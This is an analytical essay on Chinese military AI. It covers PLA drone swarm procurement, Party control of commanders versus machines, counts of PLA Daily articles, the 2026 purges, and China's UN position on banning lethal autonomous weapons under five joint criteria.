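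No single person understands everything the swarm does. The officer knows the coast but may not know why 30 drones have suddenly turned north, and the engineers who know the swarm's rules are not there watching. That makes it hard to hold the officer responsible for the turn, unless training with the same swarm had shown that it makes such turns.

### What the parade and the purchase requests show

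Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this exists in the PLA. At the Victory Day parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and collaborative combat aircraft, which are jets meant to fly alongside piloted ones. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick and two Georgetown colleagues, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, interpret the display as a message about how the PLA intends to use new technology.

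The parade is good evidence that China is interested in manned–unmanned formations and has at least built aircraft that look suited to them, but it shows little about what those aircraft can do alone. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, pointed out that it is hard to tell from a system's appearance whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled. The same weapon may also be both. Kania quotes a Chinese missile designer who expected commanders to be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, fire them and forget them, or give them new tasks in flight.

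Purchase requests are more informative because they describe what a buyer wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at the same time over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). At that range, a drone has to fly at roughly 6,000 metres to be in a ground station's line of sight, so low-flying drones would need a satellite or another aircraft to relay their orders, and an enemy could attack the relay.

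The request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted such a system. If a company built one and tested it with 80 drones, it would be a prototype, and it would become a fielded system once ordinary units received it and trained with it. Outsiders would still not know how the units set it, for instance whether an operator approved each attack or only the mission. The study's description does not make clear how many people would operate the system. If each decision took 20 seconds, one person could not steer 80 aircraft separately, but ten people might manage if each aircraft needed attention only every few minutes.

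Another request bears more directly on who decides. The buyer wanted a system that would coordinate autonomous systems and support "online feedback on human or agent scheduling simulation models". "Agent" here probably means a program, in which case the buyer wanted the option of having either a person or software assign tasks. But the wording is unclear and may refer only to a simulation.

The 9,000 requests are weaker evidence about unmanned weapons than they seem. They range from language models to smart manufacturing. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, and they found none for major weapons systems. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than equipment for whole brigades. The count excludes classified requests. The published ones are no longer online,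 and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check their wording, even though the human role may depend on a single verb.

The *Foreign Affairs* article covers a wider period and makes stronger claims about swarms. It allows that Chinese state media may oversell unmanned systems, but says its own analysis shows that the PLA "is delivering". Its first example is that the PLA is developing swarms of aerial drones that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks on it. This is significant, but it shows a capability still in development, not one already delivered. The article also stresses the gap between building autonomous drones and using them well on a contested battlefield, where an army must train operators quickly and keep its drones from destroying each other.

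The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* strengthens the researchers' claim by describing the swarms as "independently" identifying, tracking and coordinating attacks on targets. The researchers' own sentence does not include that word. They may well have meant it, but "independently" hides the possibility that a swarm identifies targets and coordinates an attack while a person still has to approve it.

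Other evidence comes from research, which precedes a request, and from contract awards, which follow one. *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an article in The Diplomat on PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, possibly in Taiwan, with little human oversight. It also mentions a separate analysis of 2,857 AI-related defence contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Research shows what some engineers are trying to achieve, but it may never leave the laboratory. A contract award is stronger evidence than a request because somebody has agreed to pay a supplier, though the supplier may still fail to deliver.

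In 2020 Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met its dictionary's definition of an "AI weapon", one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys targets. The drones displayed since then make that finding seem out of date, but in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026), experts still described the true extent of China's military AI as unclear.

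Kania also knew of no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, and no public PLA policy on testing such weapons. A published rule would help only to a limited extent. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but readers cannot tell from it how a particular American drone behaves when it loses its link. Armies have good reason to keep such settings secret, because an enemy who knew that a swarm turns back under jamming would jam it.

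Public evidence is not enough to determine whether a Chinese operator approves each target, how long the operator has to decide, or what the drones do when they lose contact. The answers may also differ between an exercise and a war, since changing them may take no more than a software update. Procurement requests for robots and autonomous vehicles are probably the best place to look for clues, because a buyer has to tell the supplier what a drone should do when it loses contact.

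## Party control of the army and trust in machines

An operator who approves every strike still acts under orders, which in China ultimately come from the Communist Party. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, called for "human primacy" in military AI and human control of all relevant weapon systems, according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). The humans he referred to could be the soldier at the screen, the officer in command or the Party's leaders.

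Lawyers and diplomats who discuss human control usually want someone to understand what a weapon is about to hit and be able to stop it. The Party wants the army to do what Party leaders order and nothing else. A drone that a lieutenant steers and fires by hand is fully under human control, but the lieutenant could turn it on a government building. A missile that launches only on a code from Beijing and then picks its own targets gives the Party much more control, although nobody approves what it hits.

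These two kinds of control came into conflict long before AI weapons. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. The Party saw his refusal as a failure of control, and a court martial sent him to prison. But a machine would not have refused, and his refusal was the kind of human judgement that many opponents of autonomous weapons want to preserve.

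### How the Party commands the army

In 1938 Mao wrote that "the Party commands the gun", and the PLA still follows that principle. Commanders lead their units jointly with political commissars, and both sit on a Party committee that makes the main decisions collectively. In an emergency, a commander may act first and report to the committee afterwards. The "Chairman Responsibility System" gives Xi the final say over the armed forces.

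Most of this system works on people. The Party chooses, teaches and promotes officers and can imprison them, none of which affects a program. But it can control software by deciding who writes it, testing it before use and changing every copy at once. A committee could approve a defence system's settings months in advance, though it could not meet in the 50 seconds before an anti-ship missile arrives.

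Xi's hold on the army may also be looser than the formal arrangements suggest. Wuthnow argues in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?* that Xi has largely preserved the PLA's traditional autonomy from the Party leadership, partly to consolidate power and partly to persuade the army to accept reforms and concentrate on preparing for war. If Wuthnow is right, officers and engineers probably settle most questions about what a weapon may do by itself, except obviously political ones.

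How much speed the Party would give up for tighter control also depends on what it wants the army for. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a long debate about this among foreign analysts. Some think the PLA's role as the last defender of Party rule limits what it can do in a war, a view that the paper's title contradicts. An army that exists mainly to protect the Party can accept slow weapons if they are obedient, but slowness would be a much greater handicap if it had to beat the United States.

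### Military ethics as a Party matter

The Party's command also affects what Chinese officers mean by ethics. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, explains that the PLA treats military ethics as a political subject in which right conduct follows from the Party's guidance. PLA training teaches soldiers to emulate models such as Lei Feng, a soldier the Party has celebrated for selflessness since the 1960s, and uses slogans such as "Follow the Party! Fight to win! Forge exemplary conduct!"

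Metcalf sees autonomous weapons as a special problem for the PLA, which has to benefit from autonomy while giving the Party the absolute control it demands, a task Metcalf calls "squaring the circle". At some point the operator of an autonomous weapon "relinquishes" control to software, and Metcalf thinks current PLA doctrine does not accept that.

Metcalf cites no doctrinal text for this claim, and it seems too strong. A crew that fires an ordinary ballistic missile also gives up control of it, and Chinese warships carry automatic anti-missile guns. In 2019 *PLA Daily* printed Yuan Yun's proposal to let machines command air-defence battles. The Party evidently tolerates some loss of control after launch, but it is difficult to say how much the weapon may decide during that time.

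The Chinese texts that Metcalf examined are also much less political than this account of PLA ethics suggests. Metcalf found only a handful with some authority, and none of them discusses the Party in connection with AI. In *PLA Daily* in April 2020, Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu worried that responsibility for a smart weapon's mistake would become hard to assign because designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all share it. In March 2021 the newspaper printed a debate between Liang and Hong in which neither appealed to the Party's authority. Liang expected unmanned systems to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong replied that people must keep the "right to fire", citing the law of war and the civilians killed by American drones.

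Metcalf suggests that the Party's role may be implicit. PLA researchers often write indirectly, for instance by summarising Western scholars' worries about accountability, because recommending policy is the Party's prerogative. Silence about the Party could therefore be a sign of deep Party control, but it could equally mean that these researchers regard the ethics of AI as an ordinary professional question. Metcalf's sources are too few to settle this.

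Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, drew on a wider range of official, military and academic sources and found three defining principles:

- Ethics depends on the country. Chinese writers move away from a single universal standard towards frameworks based on sovereignty, in which each state has a large say in what its own forces may do.
- Human control is led by the Party. The people who must stay in charge act under its leadership.
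- Ambiguity is useful. Vague wording lets China take part in international cooperation while protecting its national security.

A position paper that China submitted to a United Nations conference in December 2021 illustrates the first and third principles. The passage Metcalf quotes asks countries to uphold "the common values of humanity" and also to observe "national or regional ethical norms". The paper does not say what happens when these conflict, so a government could appeal to whichever suited it.

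The second principle is the most direct statement of whose control is meant, but it does not require anyone to approve individual strikes. If Xi orders an attack and a Party committee approves the plan, control has been Party-led from the start, even if a swarm chooses the targets. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson conclude that Chinese writers take the ethics of military AI seriously but debate it on their own political terms, which creates both openings and friction for international rules. Some of the friction probably comes from the phrase "human control", which a foreign diplomat may take to mean a person checking a target, while a Chinese official may be thinking of the chain of command.

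### Distrust of officers as a reason to use machines

Foreign analysts draw opposite conclusions from the Party's wish for control. Some expect leaders who distrust their officers to prefer machines. *Operational Environment 2024-2034* (2024), published by the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), states that China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA, "especially at the lower levels", and want to replace as many of the individual soldier's decisions as possible with "machine-driven guidance".

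It cites no source alongside this claim, and a few pages later it describes the PLA as professionalising its officers and sergeants and trying to make its leaders more adaptable, innovative and creative. It would be odd, though possible, for an army to train soldiers in initiative while planning to take their decisions away. The passage also contrasts a Chinese "science" of war with an American "art" that relies on soldiers' intuition, a contrast likely to appeal to American soldiers. Machine guidance would do little about the usual forms of military corruption, such as buying promotions or taking bribes from suppliers.

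Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul make a more careful version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs*. They think China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-changing conflict. Systems that help leaders understand and predict an enemy's movements might make up for the PLA's lack of battlefield experience. They write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such systems in place of its weak and inexperienced officers. They also warn that relying too heavily on computer analysis could lead commanders to misread military and diplomatic signals.

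"Distrust" of officers can mean doubt about their competence or about their loyalty, and the Party would want different machines for each. If a colonel is loyal but has never fought, the Party might want software that gives the colonel good advice. Advice would not help with an experienced colonel who might be disloyal, so the Party would want software that reports on the colonel, or weapons that don't need one. The procurement requests show plenty of interest in decision support, which fits worries about competence better than worries about loyalty.

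They also fit an explanation that does not involve distrust. The *Foreign Affairs* article itself notes that many Chinese projects resemble American ones, and the Pentagon is buying decision-support software too. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, six years before the current wave of purges began. China's interest in military AI therefore does not require an explanation specific to Chinese politics, though distrust could affect how the PLA uses what it buys.

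Chinese authors hardly ever propose AI as a remedy for bad officers. None of the 52 articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey argued that AI should make up for weaknesses such as the "five incapables", although several argued that it could help the PLA catch up with or overtake the American military. Wang and colleagues at RAND mention making up for officers' weaknesses only as a possible use of AI to watch for. The PLA authors they read preferred training, and one group suggested lending officers to big national construction projects to practise working with AI before returning to their units.

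This is only moderate evidence against the claim that machines will replace officers, because officers have good reason not to criticise their colleagues in print, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan's articles predate most of the purges. A plan to replace officers, if one existed, would not appear first in articles like these.

### Machines that the Party cannot punish

The opposite conclusion is that a party that insists on obedience will be slow to give authority to machines. The threat of punishment can deter an officer from disobeying, but it has no effect on a neural network. An officer can also explain a decision to an investigator, whereas often nobody can say why a network chose one target over another. Metcalf's squared circle is a version of this argument.

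The Party can still punish the people around the machine, which weakens the argument about punishment. Pollpeter and Kerrigan summarise a 2018 proposal by the Chinese legal writer Chen Cong for assigning responsibility. When people and machines decide together, the people are responsible for human errors. When AI only supplies information, the commander is responsible for everything. In air defence, where a system may have to act without a human decision, the developer is liable. But the developer might be an engineer at a company, who is not subject to military discipline as an officer is.

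The lack of explanation for the software's decisions is a more serious obstacle. A leader who orders a brigade to hold its fire needs to know that it will, and good past performance is poor evidence of that if the software has never been used in a similar crisis. A hidden flaw in widely used software could also affect every formation at once, while a disloyal general commands only one. Wang and colleagues report that PLA researchers already worry that enemies could exploit backdoors in AI systems.

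On the other hand, machines have a political advantage over officers because they don't form factions or plot out of ambition. If the leadership trusts the small group of people who control the software, it may find a large force of drones easier to trust than a large number of junior officers. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the Party thinks it can make software politically reliable.

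In a RAND study, Wang and colleagues found no PLA journal articles or reports specifically about making AI "politically reliable", even though civilian departments were introducing rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for content that defames the PLA. They also found little discussion of AI that escapes control. They suggest that the PLA may assume any military system will conform to political requirements. If so, the fear of disobedient machines has influenced Chinese research less than the argument about obedience implies. In 2019, however, specialists at the Academy of Military Science listed among the risks a superintelligence that might control or even enslave society.

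### Counting what *PLA Daily* prints

The largest body of evidence on the official line comes from Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo. Lim collected more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. From these, Lim selected about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or Party control, then counted those that give a human commander final authority over AI-enabled operations or responsibility for them.

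| Articles in *PLA Daily* | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the commander's final authority or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | |

The newspaper printed such statements almost once a week in 2018 and about three times a week in 2025. Their number grew faster than AI coverage did. If both had grown at the same rate, there would have been 117 statements in 2025 instead of 153.

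Much of that difference probably reflects growth in coverage of AI and command. Articles that link the two are the ones likely to mention a commander's authority, and Lim reports that they roughly tripled. At that rate, 45 articles would have become about 135. Relative to how much it wrote about AI and command, the newspaper therefore affirmed the commander's authority only slightly more often than it had seven years earlier. Since "roughly tripled" is imprecise, there may have been no relative increase. The figures are better evidence that the newspaper's position held steady as coverage grew than that its editors became more insistent.

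The method also limits what the counts can show. Lim searched the full text of each article for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, and did not sort the articles by hand or with an automated classifier. An article counted if it had wording such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" or "human-in-the-loop". Such a search could pick up a description of American policy, or a forecast that the human in the loop will soon have little to do. It would also miss an author who expressed these ideas in unusual words. Lim acknowledges that the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain framings and cannot replace close reading. They also do not show whether "the commander decides" refers to a whole campaign or to a single shot.

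Lim finds almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. The usual argument is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Articles make this case in operational terms, such as the commander and the battlefield, well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. This fits Metcalf's finding from a much smaller sample, but Lim warns against reading too much into the difference. Professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. Officers also have an interest in being seen as irreplaceable, so an officer who defends the commander's role may also be defending the officer corps against software or political interference.

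Reading the newspaper for hints is risky too. The Jamestown Foundation calls it an inexact science whose conclusions can often be verified only after the fact. In the same analysis, the foundation identifies an article about a Korean War hero later convicted of corruption, printed a week before the army's most senior general came under investigation. In retrospect, the article looks like a veiled warning.

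### The purges of 2026

That general was Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang and Liu Zhenli, who headed the Joint Staff Department, the PLA's centre for operational planning. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, only one of the six generals who joined the commission in 2022 remains, a political commissar who specialised in discipline and personnel. The purges go far beyond the commission. CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* introduces a database, limited to generals and lieutenant generals, of more than 100 officers purged or possibly purged since 2022.

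As of August 2026, Xi had not filled the gaps. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders and that acting officers filled nearly half. Xi could have restored the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. Lim infers that Xi either accepts some damage to the army in exchange for loyalty or regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial, because Xi and a personal staff hold operational authority.

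Lim connects the vacancies to AI. The PLA's newspaper calls experienced commanders irreplaceable while Xi removes them, and the leadership invests in systems that could do part of their work. Lim attributes the purges to distrust of people and the investment to hope in machines, and suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to repair the damage.

The contradiction is real, but the idea of a wager is a guess about motive. Xi may have removed Zhang and Liu over corruption, loyalty or the pace of modernization without considering AI, and Lim concedes that Xi's reasons are uncertain. Lim also reports that Wuthnow expects the disruption to be temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have less standing to contradict Xi. If the gap in the high command is temporary, the Party has less reason to redesign command around machines, particularly since testing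 software takes years, far longer than promoting new generals.

The purges could also make the machines less reliable. An article in Small Wars Journal accepts that political control probably improved loyalty, discipline and morale in the Korean War, but expects the present purges to reduce the PLA's effectiveness for some time because its operations now depend on sensors and large amounts of information. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report only good news, and that decision-support software may then use those reports as data.

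Suppose ten missile brigades each report that 27 of their 30 launchers are ready to fire, when only 18 are. Planning software counts 270 launchers and approves a plan that needs 240, but only 180 will work. An experienced chief of staff who knew the brigade commanders might doubt the reports. The software could learn to discount them only if it had some accurate figures to compare them with.

Lim limits this argument to systems that rely on human reports, such as those for readiness, logistics and personnel, so it does not cover a program that recognises ships in satellite pictures. But AI advice to senior commanders depends on what officers below them dare to admit, and this is where the leadership would most want AI to make up for weak officers.

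*PLA Daily* discusses both data for AI and data fabrication, but Lim found no article that connects officers' political reasons for lying with the data that military AI would use. About 340 articles in Lim's collection link AI to the quality or management of data, including nine from 2018 and 77 from 2025. The term for data fabrication (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

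The newspaper may be unable to print the connection, because doing so would imply that Xi's own campaign is a cause of bad data, or officers may not have noticed it. Lim relies only on the first explanation and argues that an army cannot work on a problem in a forum where nobody is allowed to mention it. That is true of the newspaper, but the PLA could still discuss the problem in classified meetings. If the rules against false reporting worked, they would improve the data even if nobody mentioned AI.

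AI could also help to expose the lies, a possibility Lim does not consider. If a brigade claims that 27 launchers took part in an exercise but used fuel for 18, software can flag the difference. Wang and colleagues report that a *People's Daily* article on preparations for the September 2025 parade mentioned the use of AI to register and monitor military equipment. The same technique would also suit a leadership that doubts its officers' reports, and it would not require giving AI any authority to command.

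### What would settle the question

The two conclusions could both be true. A leadership could distrust its officers enough to have software check and advise them, but trust the software too little to let it give orders. That seems the most likely arrangement at present, because the purchases show strong interest in decision support and the official press consistently leaves authority with commanders. Evidence that the PLA wants machines to replace officers is thin, consisting mainly of TRADOC's unsourced sentence and the hedged suggestions from Georgetown and RAND.

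The best new evidence would be the rules for what happens when an officer and a machine disagree. If officers must explain to a superior why they rejected the software's plan, but not why they accepted it, the machine has gained authority over them even if they still sign the orders. If the software sends reports straight to discipline inspectors, that would also suggest that distrust of officers is driving its use. If officers must instead justify accepting the plan and can switch the system off without permission, the Party is keeping the machine subordinate.

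Purchase requests could provide some of this evidence, because a buyer who cares about obedience has to specify it. Requirements for explanations, central recall or a second person's approval would support the view that the Party distrusts machines, while requests for systems that keep working when a commander is absent or overruled would support the other view. Comparing requests from before and after January 2026 would also help, since a shift towards automated command in the formations that lost their leaders would support Lim's argument much more strongly than a general rise in AI spending would.

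Research on politically reliable AI would be harder to interpret. Publication of such research by the PLA would show that the Party sees obedience in machines as an unsolved problem. But if the research succeeded, it would remove one of the Party's main reasons to keep officers in charge.

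## Human control in China's position on autonomous weapons

China has explained its view of human control to other governments mainly in Geneva, at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a formal group of governmental experts. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

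Each state in the talks has to decide which weapons a treaty should ban outright and how much human involvement it should require for the rest. China has described in detail which weapons it would ban, but has only loosely described the human involvement it would require for others.

### From the 2016 paper to the 2022 paper

In December 2016 China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The laser protocol, which dates from 1995, bans states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not from developing them.

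China's next paper, in April 2018, listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon and no longer mentioned a protocol. Days later, on 13 April, its delegation told the meeting that China wished to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of advocacy groups, welcomed the statement and added China and three other countries to its list of ban supporters that week, bringing the total to 26. But the delegation stressed that it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

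Kania rightly concluded that the diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons. China's position was still consistent, because a ban on use leaves a state free to develop and stockpile weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but several great powers kept producing them for decades.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers all military AI and does not mention the five characteristics. It calls for "relevant weapon systems" to be under human control, for efforts to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and for people to bear final responsibility.

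China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) combines these ideas. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It repeats the five characteristics from 2018 in almost the same words, but uses them to define only the unacceptable kind. In 2018 they defined all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked one of them was outside the discussion. Under the 2022 paper, such a weapon may still need regulation.

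### The five criteria

For China, an unacceptable autonomous weapon has these characteristics:

1. **Lethality (L).** It carries enough of a payload to kill, and has the means to do so.
2. **Autonomy (A).** No person intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
3. **Impossibility of termination (T).** Once it has started, nobody has any way to stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing (I).** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
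5. **Evolution (E).** It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposes to ban weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Written as a formula, with ∧ meaning "and":

Unacceptable = L ∧ A ∧ T ∧ I ∧ E

A weapon that lacks any one of the five therefore falls outside the ban, however dangerous it is in the other four respects. The paper describes the list as "not limited to" these five, but adding a sixth criterion with "and" could only narrow the ban. To widen it, negotiators would have to drop a criterion or replace an "and" with an "or".

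The fourth criterion probably narrows the ban most. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and a machine that killed regardless of target would be as dangerous to its owner's troops as to the enemy's. Under the PLA dictionary's definition, an AI weapon must be able to distinguish between targets, so it falls outside the ban that China's diplomats propose.

The second and fifth criteria, autonomy and evolution, are hard to apply. If "the entire process" of a task includes the officer's order to launch, no weapon that a person launches counts as autonomous. Inspectors could check whether a weapon's software can change itself after launch, but not whether the changes will exceed human expectations, and it is unclear whose expectations count. China acknowledges part of the problem by asking for more specific ways to evaluate both criteria.

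### Three weapons under the test

The first of three hypothetical weapons is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one searches for radars by itself, but an operator can abort the attack by radio. The second is the swarm of 100 drones sent to destroy mobile radars along a coast. Engineers fixed its recognition model before launch, and jamming has cut it off from its officer. The third is a drone that hunts missile launchers without supervision or a recall link and revises its own description of a launcher as it goes.

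| Criterion | Loitering munition with an abort link | Jammed swarm with a fixed model | Drone that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, if the operator does nothing | Yes, after launch | Yes, after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | No, while the link works | Yes, while the jamming lasts | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Depends on the reading |
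| Evolution | No | No | Yes, if it learns something nobody expected |
| Banned? | No | No | Possibly |

The abort link keeps the munition outside the ban even if the operator has little chance to use it. A munition that dives at 100 metres a second from 1,000 metres away hits in ten seconds, and the operator has to notice a mistake and send the abort order before then.

In March 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes a button. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) consider it difficult to verify which account is true. The dispute would hardly matter under China's criteria, because even a Kargu-2 that chose its own targets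 would fall outside the ban if it attacked only certain kinds of target.

The jammed swarm is a harder case for anyone who thinks the ban is adequate. Nobody can stop the swarm, but the ban doesn't cover it because it doesn't meet two of the criteria. It attacks only what it identifies as a radar, so it doesn't kill "regardless of targets", even if it mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one. The drones may also move as a group in ways that surprise their engineers, but the fifth criterion requires learning as well, and the swarm's model doesn't change.

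The learning drone comes closest to being banned. Suppose it finds several launchers hidden among lorries, concludes that lorries parked under trees are targets, and starts to attack them. Nobody foresaw this or can recall the drone. Read literally, the fourth criterion still doesn't cover it, because the drone prefers some targets to others. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a weapon unable to tell a delivery lorry from a launcher is indiscriminate, which is closer to what the word means in the laws of war. But even then, the manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a recall link.

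In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, also proposed a narrow ban, on weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" (quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*). That ban would probably not cover the swarm either, because an officer in a chain of command launched it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for much more. It wants to prohibit any autonomous weapon that is unpredictable or directly targets people, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under that rule, the learning drone would be illegal because it is unpredictable, even if someone could recall it.

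### How much human involvement is enough

China's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding than its ban. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it is "always under human control", people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war. In 2021 China asked only for "efforts" to make suspension possible.

The jammed swarm doesn't fit this description of acceptable weapons, because nobody can suspend it. It therefore falls into neither of the two categories China proposes, unacceptable and acceptable. If a treaty required every weapon outside the ban to be under human control and possible to suspend, China's position would be stricter than its critics believe, and many weapons that must work under jamming would be illegal. If the description is only an ideal, states may use whatever the ban doesn't cover. The looser reading seems more likely, since China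 also wants countries to decide on measures "based on their own national situation".

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University, adopts the looser reading in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He says China requires "appropriate" human involvement for everything outside the ban, and thinks this standard is closer to having a supervisor who can step in than to having an operator approve each target. "Appropriate" is a fair summary, but the 2022 paper does not use the word. Its phrase is "necessary human-machine interaction throughout the life cycle", which is just as vague about how much interaction is needed. It may be even more permissive about timing, because a weapon's life cycle includes design, testing and training. A state could argue that people had interacted with the swarm enough before it took off.

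Mako also writes that China insists on "meaningful human control". China's papers of 2021 and 2022 call for "human control" without the adjective, which makes a considerable difference. British campaigners introduced the longer phrase in 2013 to exclude cases in which a person presses a button without knowing what will happen. Bode and colleagues take three conditions for it from research on how people work with machines:

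- The operator understands how the system reaches its decisions.
- The operator knows enough about the situation.
- The operator is able to question what the system proposes.

They conclude that operators of existing air-defence systems do not meet these conditions. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado was in control in the ordinary sense but did not meet the conditions.

The American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is about judgement instead of control. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not steer the weapon by hand. Under the directive's firmer requirements, a weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it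 cannot, it must stop or request new instructions. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised defence of a ship against a mass attack.

None of these standards is the strictest in every case. Suppose an officer has watched a small island for a week and knows that its only radars are military. The officer launches munitions that nobody can recall and that will destroy any radar there in the next 20 minutes. The attack could satisfy the American rule, because the officer used judgement and set firm limits. It might count as meaningful control if the officer also understood the software. But the munitions would not meet China's description of an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend the attack.

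An operator supervising an air-defence battery in crowded airspace might have a stop button but not know why the system labels some aircraft as missiles. The battery would meet China's condition on suspension, which does not require the operator to understand the system. Of the three conditions for meaningful control, it would meet at most the one on knowledge of the situation. Whether it meets the American rule depends on who decides what is "appropriate".

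The standards also differ in whom they bind. The Pentagon's directive applies to its own forces, though the Pentagon can rewrite it or grant waivers. China's papers are proposals to other states and give no orders to the PLA. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China must review new weapons for legality, but Mako points out that it reveals very little about those reviews. Other major powers are not much more open. Mako also argues that the more autonomy a weapon has, the harder it is to establish which commander is accountable for an unlawful strike. China's principle that people are finally responsible does not solve this problem because it does not specify which people are responsible.

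### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Mako thinks China benefits from this vagueness and has little reason to give it up. Demanding all five characteristics lets Chinese diplomats express humanitarian concern while the PLA develops almost any weapon it wants. Kania made much the same argument in 2018 and connected it with "legal warfare", the PLA's practice of using law to portray an adversary as the wrongdoer and keep its own freedom of action.

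Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, agree that China defines these weapons narrowly but explain it differently. They find that competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy pull China's position in different directions. Practices here are what people in each field routinely do, which shapes how much human control they come to see as normal. On this account, the ambiguity in China's position need not have been a single planner's choice.

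China's papers contain language that suits each of these fields, though this only illustrates the theory. Companies that sell drones and software benefit from the 2018 warning against anything that might impede AI development. Scientists who worry about misuse would welcome the call for ethical norms. The PLA gains from the references to legitimate defence, and diplomats can point to the proposed ban.

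The reversal of April 2018 looks more like the result of competing practices than of a careful plan. A government that wanted credit for supporting a ban would probably not have left it out of its paper a few days earlier. The five criteria look less accidental, because they stayed almost unchanged for at least four years and exclude practically every weapon an army would want. The two explanations are compatible, since a compromise between ministries can last because each finds it useful.

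Qiao-Franco and Bode also interviewed Chinese delegates, who did not consider the definition narrow. According to an extract in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons without any human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may have been sincere. A weapon that improves itself in the field sounds less like science fiction now than it did in 2018. But their forecast supports only the criteria for autonomy and evolution. It does not explain why states should ban a weapon that nobody oversees only if it is also indiscriminate and impossible to stop.

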